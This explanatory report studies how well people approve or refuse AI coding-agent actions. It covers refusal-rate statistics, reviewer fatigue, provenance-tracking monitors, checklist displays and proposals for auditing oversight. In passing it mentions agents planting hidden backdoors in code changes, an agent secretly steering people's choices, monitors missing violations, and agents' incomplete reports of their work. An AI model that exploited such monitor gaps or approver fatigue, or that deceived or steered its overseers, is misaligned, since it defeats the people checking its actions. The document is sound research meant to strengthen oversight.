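Without safe twins like those in the tests of Caper, an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Researchers use signal detection theory to measure discernment separately from caution. In this theory, each request gives the approver some impression of danger. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but some safe requests seem more dangerous than some harmful ones. The approver refuses a request when the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

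The theory starts from two rates:

hit rate H = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

false refusal rate F = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

The hit rate is 100 percent minus the unsafe approval rate. From these two rates come *sensitivity*, written d′, and the *decision threshold*, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between an approver's average impressions of harmful and harmless requests, and it is zero if the approver can't tell them apart. A positive threshold means an approver tends to approve requests, and a negative one means they tend to refuse them.

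| Approver | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 84% | 84% | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A, B and C would get the same score on a test that counted only harmful requests, even though B refuses at random. C and D are equally good at recognizing danger, but D would score much lower because D needs more convincing before refusing. Training in what commands do might raise D's sensitivity, whereas a reminder that mistakes are serious might only lower D's threshold for refusing.

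Anthropic's experiment gives a hit rate of 13.6 percent for the testers but no false refusal rate. If they refused 3 percent of harmless requests, which is roughly how often Claude Code users refuse any prompt, their d′ would be 0.8. If they refused 13.6 percent of harmless requests, their d′ would be zero, because they would have refused harmful and harmless requests equally often.

The experiment has no false refusal rate for auto mode either. In the March test, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of presumably harmless actions. Combining that figure with the 89 percent gives a d′ of about 3.9, but the two tests used different actions and different versions of the product. Auto mode's advantage is so large that it is probably more discerning than the testers were, but how much more is unknown.

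In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who answered a prompt for every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive actions and refused 5.9 percent of the ones their tasks required. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so as a group they distinguished excessive actions from required ones fairly well but leaned towards approval.

Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions of everyday actions, and they had far more reason than Anthropic's testers to expect a problem, since seven of their 18 prompts involved excessive actions. The results therefore don't show that Yan's participants were four times as careful.

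### Why people miss rare dangers

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of threats people missed in one simulated baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50 to 1 percent.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were fairly rare (at most 30 percent of the time) and searches where they appeared about half the time. Rarity raised the decision threshold by 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Its effect on sensitivity was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. People could recognize the targets about as well, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The shifts were larger in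 smaller studies, a sign of possible publication bias, so 1.80 may be too high.

A higher threshold also produces fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people wrongly suspect fewer bags and clear bags more quickly. An approver with a higher threshold would likewise interrupt the agent less often and work faster, but would approve more harmful actions.

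Becoming less suspicious when danger is rare can even be rational. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[ (1 − h) ÷ h × cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of an unsafe approval ]

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the approver's d′ is 2. If an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the best threshold is 2.3. An approver who uses it refuses only about 10 percent of harmful requests, close to the share that Anthropic's testers refused. If an unsafe approval is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold is almost zero, and the approver refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones. Refusing few harmful requests is therefore a sensible policy when mistakes are small, but not when losses are irreversible.

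Detection rates fall further when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches by game players. Players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This suggests that detection depends on how often each kind of danger appears, as well as how often danger appears overall. An approver who often sees risky deletions might still miss a command that quietly changes who can read a file.

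These experiments involved looking for objects in pictures, and approving commands may work differently. The shift in threshold was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Some experiments without this feedback, in which people classified items one at a time, found the opposite effect, with people counting more things as members of a category as it became rarer. Approvers are seldom told whether they were right, but they do see that the command ran and nothing terrible happened. After a few hundred such results, they probably assume a new prompt is safe before reading it.

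Airports use fake images partly to improve threat detection, but evidence from other kinds of search is less promising for planting more threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to reduce missed targets, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with double screening.

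Frequent seeded tests also change the behavior they measure. An approver who knows that one prompt in 35 is a test expects harmful actions fairly often, so their hit rate will probably overstate how often they would stop harmful actions without tests. Anthropic's single planted command largely avoided this problem but provided little information about any individual approver.

### Long sessions and tired approvers

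Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Airport screeners show a much smaller decline over a short period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which the share of planted threats that screeners caught fell by 2 percent after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes, a rotation that developers don't have.

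Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent is a difference between groups of people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make each swap. If the choice wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by approving things faster.

If approvers do tire, asking them about everything may be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this trade-off, drawing on earlier models of tired reviewers. A program scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and a simulated reviewer decides the rest. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

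r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews before tiredness sets in. Below C, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20 percent. With C = 25, for example, reliability is 100 percent at the 25th review, 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, deliberately including many that were hard to judge, and tried different cut-off scores.

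| Reviews before tiredness (C) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones run automatically, but reviewing too many harmless ones uses up the reviewer's attention. In all three cases, the safest share of actions to send was below 100 percent.

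That result depends on the assumptions, as Turan acknowledges. Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. If C were 125 or more, the reviewer would never tire during the simulation, and the safest policy would be to send everything to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, as a real one could by taking a break. Nobody should choose settings based on the table's percentages, but the model shows why any report of an approver's hit rate should include the number of prompts.

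The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, compared with 86.4 percent overall. Tiredness within the session therefore accounts for only a small part of the failures, and a rest break would have prevented few of them. The testers may, however, have arrived with a habit of approving prompts.

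Another difficulty with seeded tests is that someone has to decide which requests count as harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers: a cautious one, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because a model played all three roles, the results don't measure how much people would disagree.

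Still, developers surely disagree about many actions, such as installing a new package or rewriting a branch's history. A test that plants a debatable request partly measures whether the approver shares the tester's opinion. Planting only obvious disasters, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem but leaves out the requests that approvers find hardest. Testers could add harder cases if several people, ideally including the project's owner, independently labelled each one in advance.

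### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's August article also compares manual approval with auto mode in real use, without planted commands. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live company database would score 7 for severity, and overwriting a temporary file would score 0.

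Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves users with real work at stake. But both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they could differ even if the modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode.

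Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may run longer and so have more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison the other way. Comparing similar tasks, or assigning the mode at random, would address both problems.

Even a fair comparison of the two modes wouldn't show how often people approve harmful requests. In a manual session without harm, the user may have refused a dangerous command, or the agent may never have proposed one. When harm did occur, a standing rule may have allowed the action without prompting the user. To calculate that rate, Anthropic would have to check whether each harmful action had produced a prompt and count the harmful requests that users refused.

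## Does showing approvers more information lead to better decisions?

Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands even though the prompts showed the danger plainly. In the invoice example, the danger is hidden, because nothing on the screen shows that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues, who devised the example, tested whether people decide better when the prompt supplies this missing history.

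### Tracing a file to its source

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, displays evidence from the file-tracking monitor described earlier, which does not rely on the agent's own account of its work. For each tool call, the monitor stores the operation, its actual arguments, the files and people involved, and the observed effects. It connects these records in a graph, with links such as "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to".

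A file's *lineage* is everything it came from, and each new file inherits it by this rule:

lineage of the new file ⊇ lineage of input 1 ∪ lineage of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means the new file's list contains at least everything in them. If the agent merged report.csv with a price list, the merged file would descend from both, and so from the raw invoices.

Judging a file by its lineage alone would be too strict, because a file of summary totals is also derived from the raw invoices, and the user wanted the auditor to have the totals. The monitor checks the user's restriction against both how the agent produced the file and who will receive it. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".

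### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompts, with 20 people per prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

The first prompt had only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third also included the user's original restriction and a chronological log of every event.

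The fourth prompt, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the decision. The user's restriction appeared at the top, word for word, with the file's history and the pending email below it. A statement just above the buttons gave the combined consequence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. People could open the events that supported the statement, but they had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

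| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the additional facts. Adding them to the short description cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and rearranging them in the ledger cut another 8.3. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the log and the ledger was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing harm. It was probably about five seconds quicker per decision, but people found both formats much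 more demanding than the short description.

The ledger seemed to help in long tasks, where people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with it, compared with 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

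Even with the ledger, people failed 18 percent of the comprehension checks and approved 24 percent of the harmful requests. The published totals don't show whether these were the same cases. If they were, the remaining problem is mainly that people misunderstood the requests. If people understood the harmful requests and approved them anyway, a clearer prompt might not help much.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better with the ledger. Their Brier score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger. The score with the short description was not much better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering "50 percent".

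### Better judgement or more refusals?

People also approved a smaller share of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more often. Sensitivity (d′) and the decision threshold (c), which the previous section used to separate discernment from caution, can show how much.

With the short description, people refused 45 percent of harmful requests and 8.3 percent of harmless ones. The calculation is

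d′ = z(45%) − z(8.3%) = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

| Prompt | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and full log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 |

At each step, people became better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones and also readier to refuse. If only their readiness to refuse had changed between the first prompt and the last, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55 to 33 percent, but people would have refused 21 percent of harmless requests. If only their discernment had changed, unsafe approvals would have fallen just to 45 percent, but false refusals would also have fallen, to 5 percent. Greater readiness to refuse therefore explains more of the drop in unsafe approvals, while better discernment kept false refusals down.

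The fall in the threshold is also more certain than the rise in sensitivity. Treating all the decisions as independent gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall and roughly 0 to 1.1 for the rise. The true intervals are wider because each person made 12 decisions, which are not independent of each other. The figures also come from pooling everyone's answers, which tends to understate a typical person's sensitivity when people's thresholds differ.

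Half of the requests in the study were harmful, but in ordinary use almost none are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people refuse at the same rates as in the study. Switching from the short description to the ledger would produce about 190 extra refusals of harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Approvers would also spend 17 more seconds on each prompt, or about 14 more minutes a day if they answer 50. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

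In practice the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request become less willing to refuse. The study can't show whether the ledger would still help them, and Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of harmful requests in future experiments.

### What the monitor misses

The volunteers saw correct consequence statements, but a real ledger can show only what its monitor finds. In the scripted tests described earlier, the monitor raised an alert for 107 of the 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. In the 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

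The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 without the links between files. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for knowing what the user asked for. The monitor caught 60 when the attack strategy was adapted to it, and 51 when the event records had gaps.

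These misses would make the ledger less useful in practice. If approvers refused 75.8 percent of the violations the monitor found and none of those it missed, they would stop about 68 percent of all violations.

The monitor could also block actions by itself. If it had blocked every action it labeled a violation or unknown, it would have stopped 113 of the 120 actual violations and 7 of the 120 harmless actions, for a d′ of about 3.1. People with the ledger had a d′ of 1.77. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases, but it suggests that software can apply a clear restriction like "summary totals only" better than a person reading the software's evidence.

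Hossain and colleagues tested automatic blocking with two small language models as the agents. Harmful effects occurred in 13 of 240 malicious runs, down from 110, while harmless tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. When event records were missing, the monitor blocked many harmless actions as unknown, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 76.7 percent. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

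### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) offers less encouraging evidence. It reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype that operates a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated the child's ticket price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website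 but accepted the result anyway, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each summary was tested on different tasks. The checklist also took the longest to use. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. With a flowchart, people can easily see that the agent visited a sensible website and still miss that it read the wrong price there.

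For the third study, the researchers added an improved checklist to the full record. It used a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross to show whether the agent had met each requirement, and linked to the supporting text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the existing display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

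| Result | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed one (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display but didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer rejections of right answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, which would make them less likely to check again.

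Even these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use a browser in both conditions, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference that would appear among people who rely on the display alone.

The ledger and the checklist seem to have had opposite effects on confidence. One possible reason is that readers of the ledger had to judge for themselves, whereas a green tick gave them a verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that the ticks raised confidence. But the two studies differed in many other ways, including the task. Comparing an attachment with a written restriction is easier than deciding whether an agent searched the web thoroughly enough.

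A good display also helps only if people recognize when their judgement is needed. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies reduced how often the agent did something problematic, but didn't equally improve people's ability to intervene once a problem was visible.

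### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only if it helps a person verify that the machine's answer is correct. In many experiments, explanations don't help people do this because checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice with costs and benefits. In a simplified version, a check is worthwhile if

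chance of harm × loss if it happens > cost of the check

Suppose an approver thinks one request in 100 is harmful and the harm would take two hours to repair. A check that always reveals the harm would save an average of 0.01 × 7,200 seconds = 72 seconds per request. It's therefore worth taking 15 seconds to follow a link to the step where the agent copied the raw rows, but not ten minutes to read a long log. An approver who skips the log may be deciding sensibly, given the prompt they have.

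The experiments in that paper fit this account. On hard tasks, people used the explanations and accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than when they saw only its answers. They accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to understand, and fewer when a correct result earned a bigger bonus.

Explanations can make an answer more convincing without helping people judge whether it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a model. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

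Three other studies compared results when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice with or without a written explanation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested ways to help people check facts in AI-generated sentences, including search results with selected quotations but no verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

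| Study and type of help | Correct decisions when the AI was right | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations only | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, two answers with explanations | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |

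In all three, the help had a clear benefit only when the AI was right. But approvers need help most when the agent is wrong. An interface can therefore raise average accuracy without preventing additional harm, especially if most of the agent's actions are good.

Jain and colleagues also tested versions of their assistant that showed more information. When people saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right in 86 percent of the cases where the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Warnings that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this. Showing opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" neither misled nor helped people. Showing only the quotations struck the best balance between helping people when the assistant was right and not misleading them when it was wrong, which supports the ledger's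 approach of showing evidence without a verdict.

That advantage disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at checking facts without help. The quotations no longer made a difference, and the version with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate overall. A prompt that helps new users of an agent may likewise do little for experienced ones, or mislead them.

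Learning from practice depends partly on finding out which decisions were wrong, and approvers seldom get that feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments on people working with AI. When people received feedback, explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the two achieved alone.

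### When the consequence statement is wrong

If the ledger records that part of a file's history is missing, it can show the gap. But the seven violations that the monitor missed outright would leave no visible gap, so the approver might see a history that looks complete and shows nothing wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement could lead people to trust the software too much, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. Nobody appears to have published such a study for approval prompts.

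In the third Magentic-UI study, the researchers wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own record, so if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with this display. The published results don't separate the answers with false ticks from the others, so the effect of the false ticks is unknown.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that false statements make decisions worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes one in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Deliberately incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people also did worse afterwards when they worked without the AI. An approver who repeatedly reads wrong statements about what commands do might similarly come to misunderstand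 those commands.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two errors that come from trusting automation too much. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. With a ledger, the first error would let a missed violation through, and the second could make someone refuse a harmless email because of a false statement about its attachment. A test would therefore need some false statements that hide violations and others that make harmless actions look like violations.

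The effort of disagreeing also affects decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when they had to correct any error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. A prompt that required a written reason for every refusal might lead people to approve harmful requests more often, even if it described the consequences perfectly.

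Some false statements are easy to catch without reading the code closely. For agents' descriptions of code changes, Gong and colleagues recommend checking whether the change is empty, whether the description is suspiciously short for the amount of code, and whether it contains leftover template text. A wrong consequence statement might not have such obvious signs. If the monitor missed the step where raw rows entered report.csv, the links in the ledger would lead only to the steps it had recorded, and the approver would have to open the file to find the rows.

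## How could the whole gap be measured?

When an approver lets an agent send the auditor a report.csv that contains raw invoice rows, the approval prompt may have left out the rows, the approver may have missed the line that mentioned them, or the approver may have noticed it and approved anyway. An investigator can measure how often each happens by following one set of harmful requests from the approval prompt to the approver's answer.

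### The chance of an informed refusal

For an informed refusal, the prompt has to show the harm, and the approver has to understand it and say no. The chance of all this happening is

P(informed refusal) = P(harm shown) × P(understood, given shown) × P(refused, given understood)

The three factors correspond to the display, comprehension and decision gaps. Multiplying them is ordinary probability, but applying that to approvals is this reference's own synthesis. Effect coverage and decision loss, introduced in earlier sections, are also this reference's own synthesis. The unweighted omission rate for agents' reports came from the SWE-chat study.

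Suppose prompts show the harm in 60 percent of harmful requests, approvers understand 70 percent of the harms shown, and they refuse 90 percent of the requests they understand to be harmful. Then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378, so approvers knowingly stop about 38 percent of harmful requests. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful requests at these rates.

| Step | Requests lost | Requests left | Informed refusals if this step never failed |
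|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt shows the harm | 400 | 600 | 630 |
| The approver understands it | 180 | 420 | 540 |
| The approver refuses | 42 | 378 | 420 |

Prompts that always showed the harm would add 252 informed refusals, not 400, because approvers would misunderstand or approve some of the newly displayed harms. The gain may be even smaller, since people might understand less of a longer prompt. Persuading approvers to be firmer would add at most 42 informed refusals.

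Approvers also refuse some harmful requests for unrelated reasons. If they refuse 5 percent of the 580 requests whose harm they didn't see or didn't understand, these 29 lucky refusals bring the total to 407, or 40.7 percent in a seeded test that only counts refusals. The refusal rate for safe twins helps to estimate how many refusals are lucky. When the prompt doesn't show the harm, a harmful request and its safe twin look the same, so approvers with no other information should refuse both equally often.

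Someone who refuses because they remember the database isn't lucky, though. The investigator should ask people why they refused and report refusals based on outside knowledge separately.

Timing failures also need their own count, as a share of all approved actions. A request that became harmful only after the review isn't among the 1,000, and even a perfect reviewer would have approved it.

An investigator has to measure all three factors on the same requests. Suppose half of the harms are obvious and half are subtle. Prompts show every obvious harm but only 20 percent of the subtle ones, an average of 60 percent. In a separate study that shows people every harm, they understand 90 percent of the obvious ones and 50 percent of the subtle ones, an average of 70 percent. Multiplying the averages suggests that people see and understand 42 percent of harms. The true figure is 50 percent, because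 the harms that prompts show are mostly the obvious ones, which people understand more often. For the same reason, an investigator can't combine one factor from the tests of Caper with another from the consent ledger experiment.

### Auditing real approvals

Planted requests show how people respond to harm, but not how often they approve something harmful in ordinary work. To find that out, an investigator can draw a random sample of real approvals and give each one to a reviewer who has plenty of time and the full evidence, including the user's request, the trace and the results of a trial run. To avoid hindsight, the reviewer shouldn't know how things turned out. The *reversal rate*, also this reference's own measure, is

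reversal rate = sampled approvals the reviewer would withdraw ÷ all sampled approvals

This rate treats a lost cache file and a lost database alike, and it ignores harmless requests that people wrongly refused. A second measure takes both into account:

cost of missing context = expected loss when deciding from the prompt − expected loss when deciding from full evidence

Decision theorists call a difference of this kind the value of information. Using it to score approval prompts is again this reference's synthesis.

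In the invented audit below, approvers allowed 200 requests and refused 10. The losses are in minutes of work, and each refusal loses six minutes while the agent finds another way.

| Requests | Number | Answer from the prompt | Answer from full evidence | Loss from the prompt | Loss from full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 189 | Approve | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless but alarming | 10 | Refuse | Approve | 60 | 0 |
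| Delete files that take an hour to rebuild | 8 | Approve | Refuse | 480 | 48 |
| Delete a database that took a week to fill | 2 | Approve | Refuse | 4,800 | 12 |
| Send an email that unexpectedly offends a client | 1 | Approve | Approve | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | **210** | | | **5,460** | **180** |

The reviewer would withdraw 10 of the 200 approvals, so the reversal rate is 5 percent. The average loss is 5,460 ÷ 210 = 26.0 minutes per request when people decide from the prompt and 180 ÷ 210 = 0.9 minutes when they decide from full evidence. Missing context therefore adds 25.1 minutes to the average loss per request. The offended client doesn't increase this figure because full evidence wouldn't have changed the answer.

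The two database deletions make up a fifth of the reversals but 91 percent of the time lost. If the sample had missed them, the reversal rate would have dropped only to 4 percent, but the time lost would have dropped to 2.4 minutes. This matters for the choice of prompt because, if reading the full evidence takes three minutes, it is well worth reading when the deletions are counted but not quite worth it when they are missed.

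Not every reversal is due to missing evidence. The original approver may have understood the harm but been in a hurry, or may disagree with the reviewer. A second reviewer with plenty of time but only the original prompt would help separate these causes. If that person would withdraw 2 percent of the approvals and the reviewer with full evidence would withdraw 5 percent, the missing evidence accounts for roughly 3 percentage points.

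### What others have proposed

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes measures for AI companies that delegate their own research to agents. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to develop these measures into a standard for what companies disclose.

Their measure of *end-to-end detection efficacy* extends the seeded test to a whole company. Testers would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, and measure the share that neither the automated monitors nor the human reviewers catch. In a similar test, American clinical laboratories must already process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

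The measure includes work that no person sees, which is most of the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its main internal platform, where monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 after software has filtered and summarized them. If those 50 were chosen at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The filtering presumably does much better, but Anthropic had not run extensive evaluations of the summaries or the human review.

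For agents like these, and for anyone who uses auto mode or standing rules, the chain formula must also be multiplied by the chance that a person is asked at all. If only one harmful action in ten led to a prompt, the 37.8 percent in the example would become 3.8 percent, and the user would depend on software to stop the rest.

An end-to-end figure can also hide a decline in human review. Suppose the monitors catch 98 percent of planted flaws. If people catch half of the rest, 1 percent get through, and if they catch none, 2 percent do. Both results look good, although the reviewers in the second case contribute nothing. Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to concentrate on human reviewers for this reason. Outsiders would notice the difference only if a company published the reviewers' catch rate separately.

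*Time to review and patch* is the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90 percent of the total time came after the review began. If the company had reported only the three minutes its staff took to respond, the process would have looked much faster than it was.

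Pistillo and colleagues also suggest watching for a sudden rise in this time, which could mean reviewers are overwhelmed. At 50 reviews a week, a burst of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would probably find more reviewers in an emergency.

For major decisions, such as whether to release a model, they propose planting flawed recommendations from agents and measuring how often people override them. They cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

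*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 draft for banks, attaches a consequence to poor approvals. It sorts agents into five tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. A loan agent in this tier might gather an applicant's credit history but pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

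To claim T2, a bank needs logs showing that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even with approval prompts switched on. The draft also suggests periodically inserting wrong but harmless proposals, and intercepting them before they run, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

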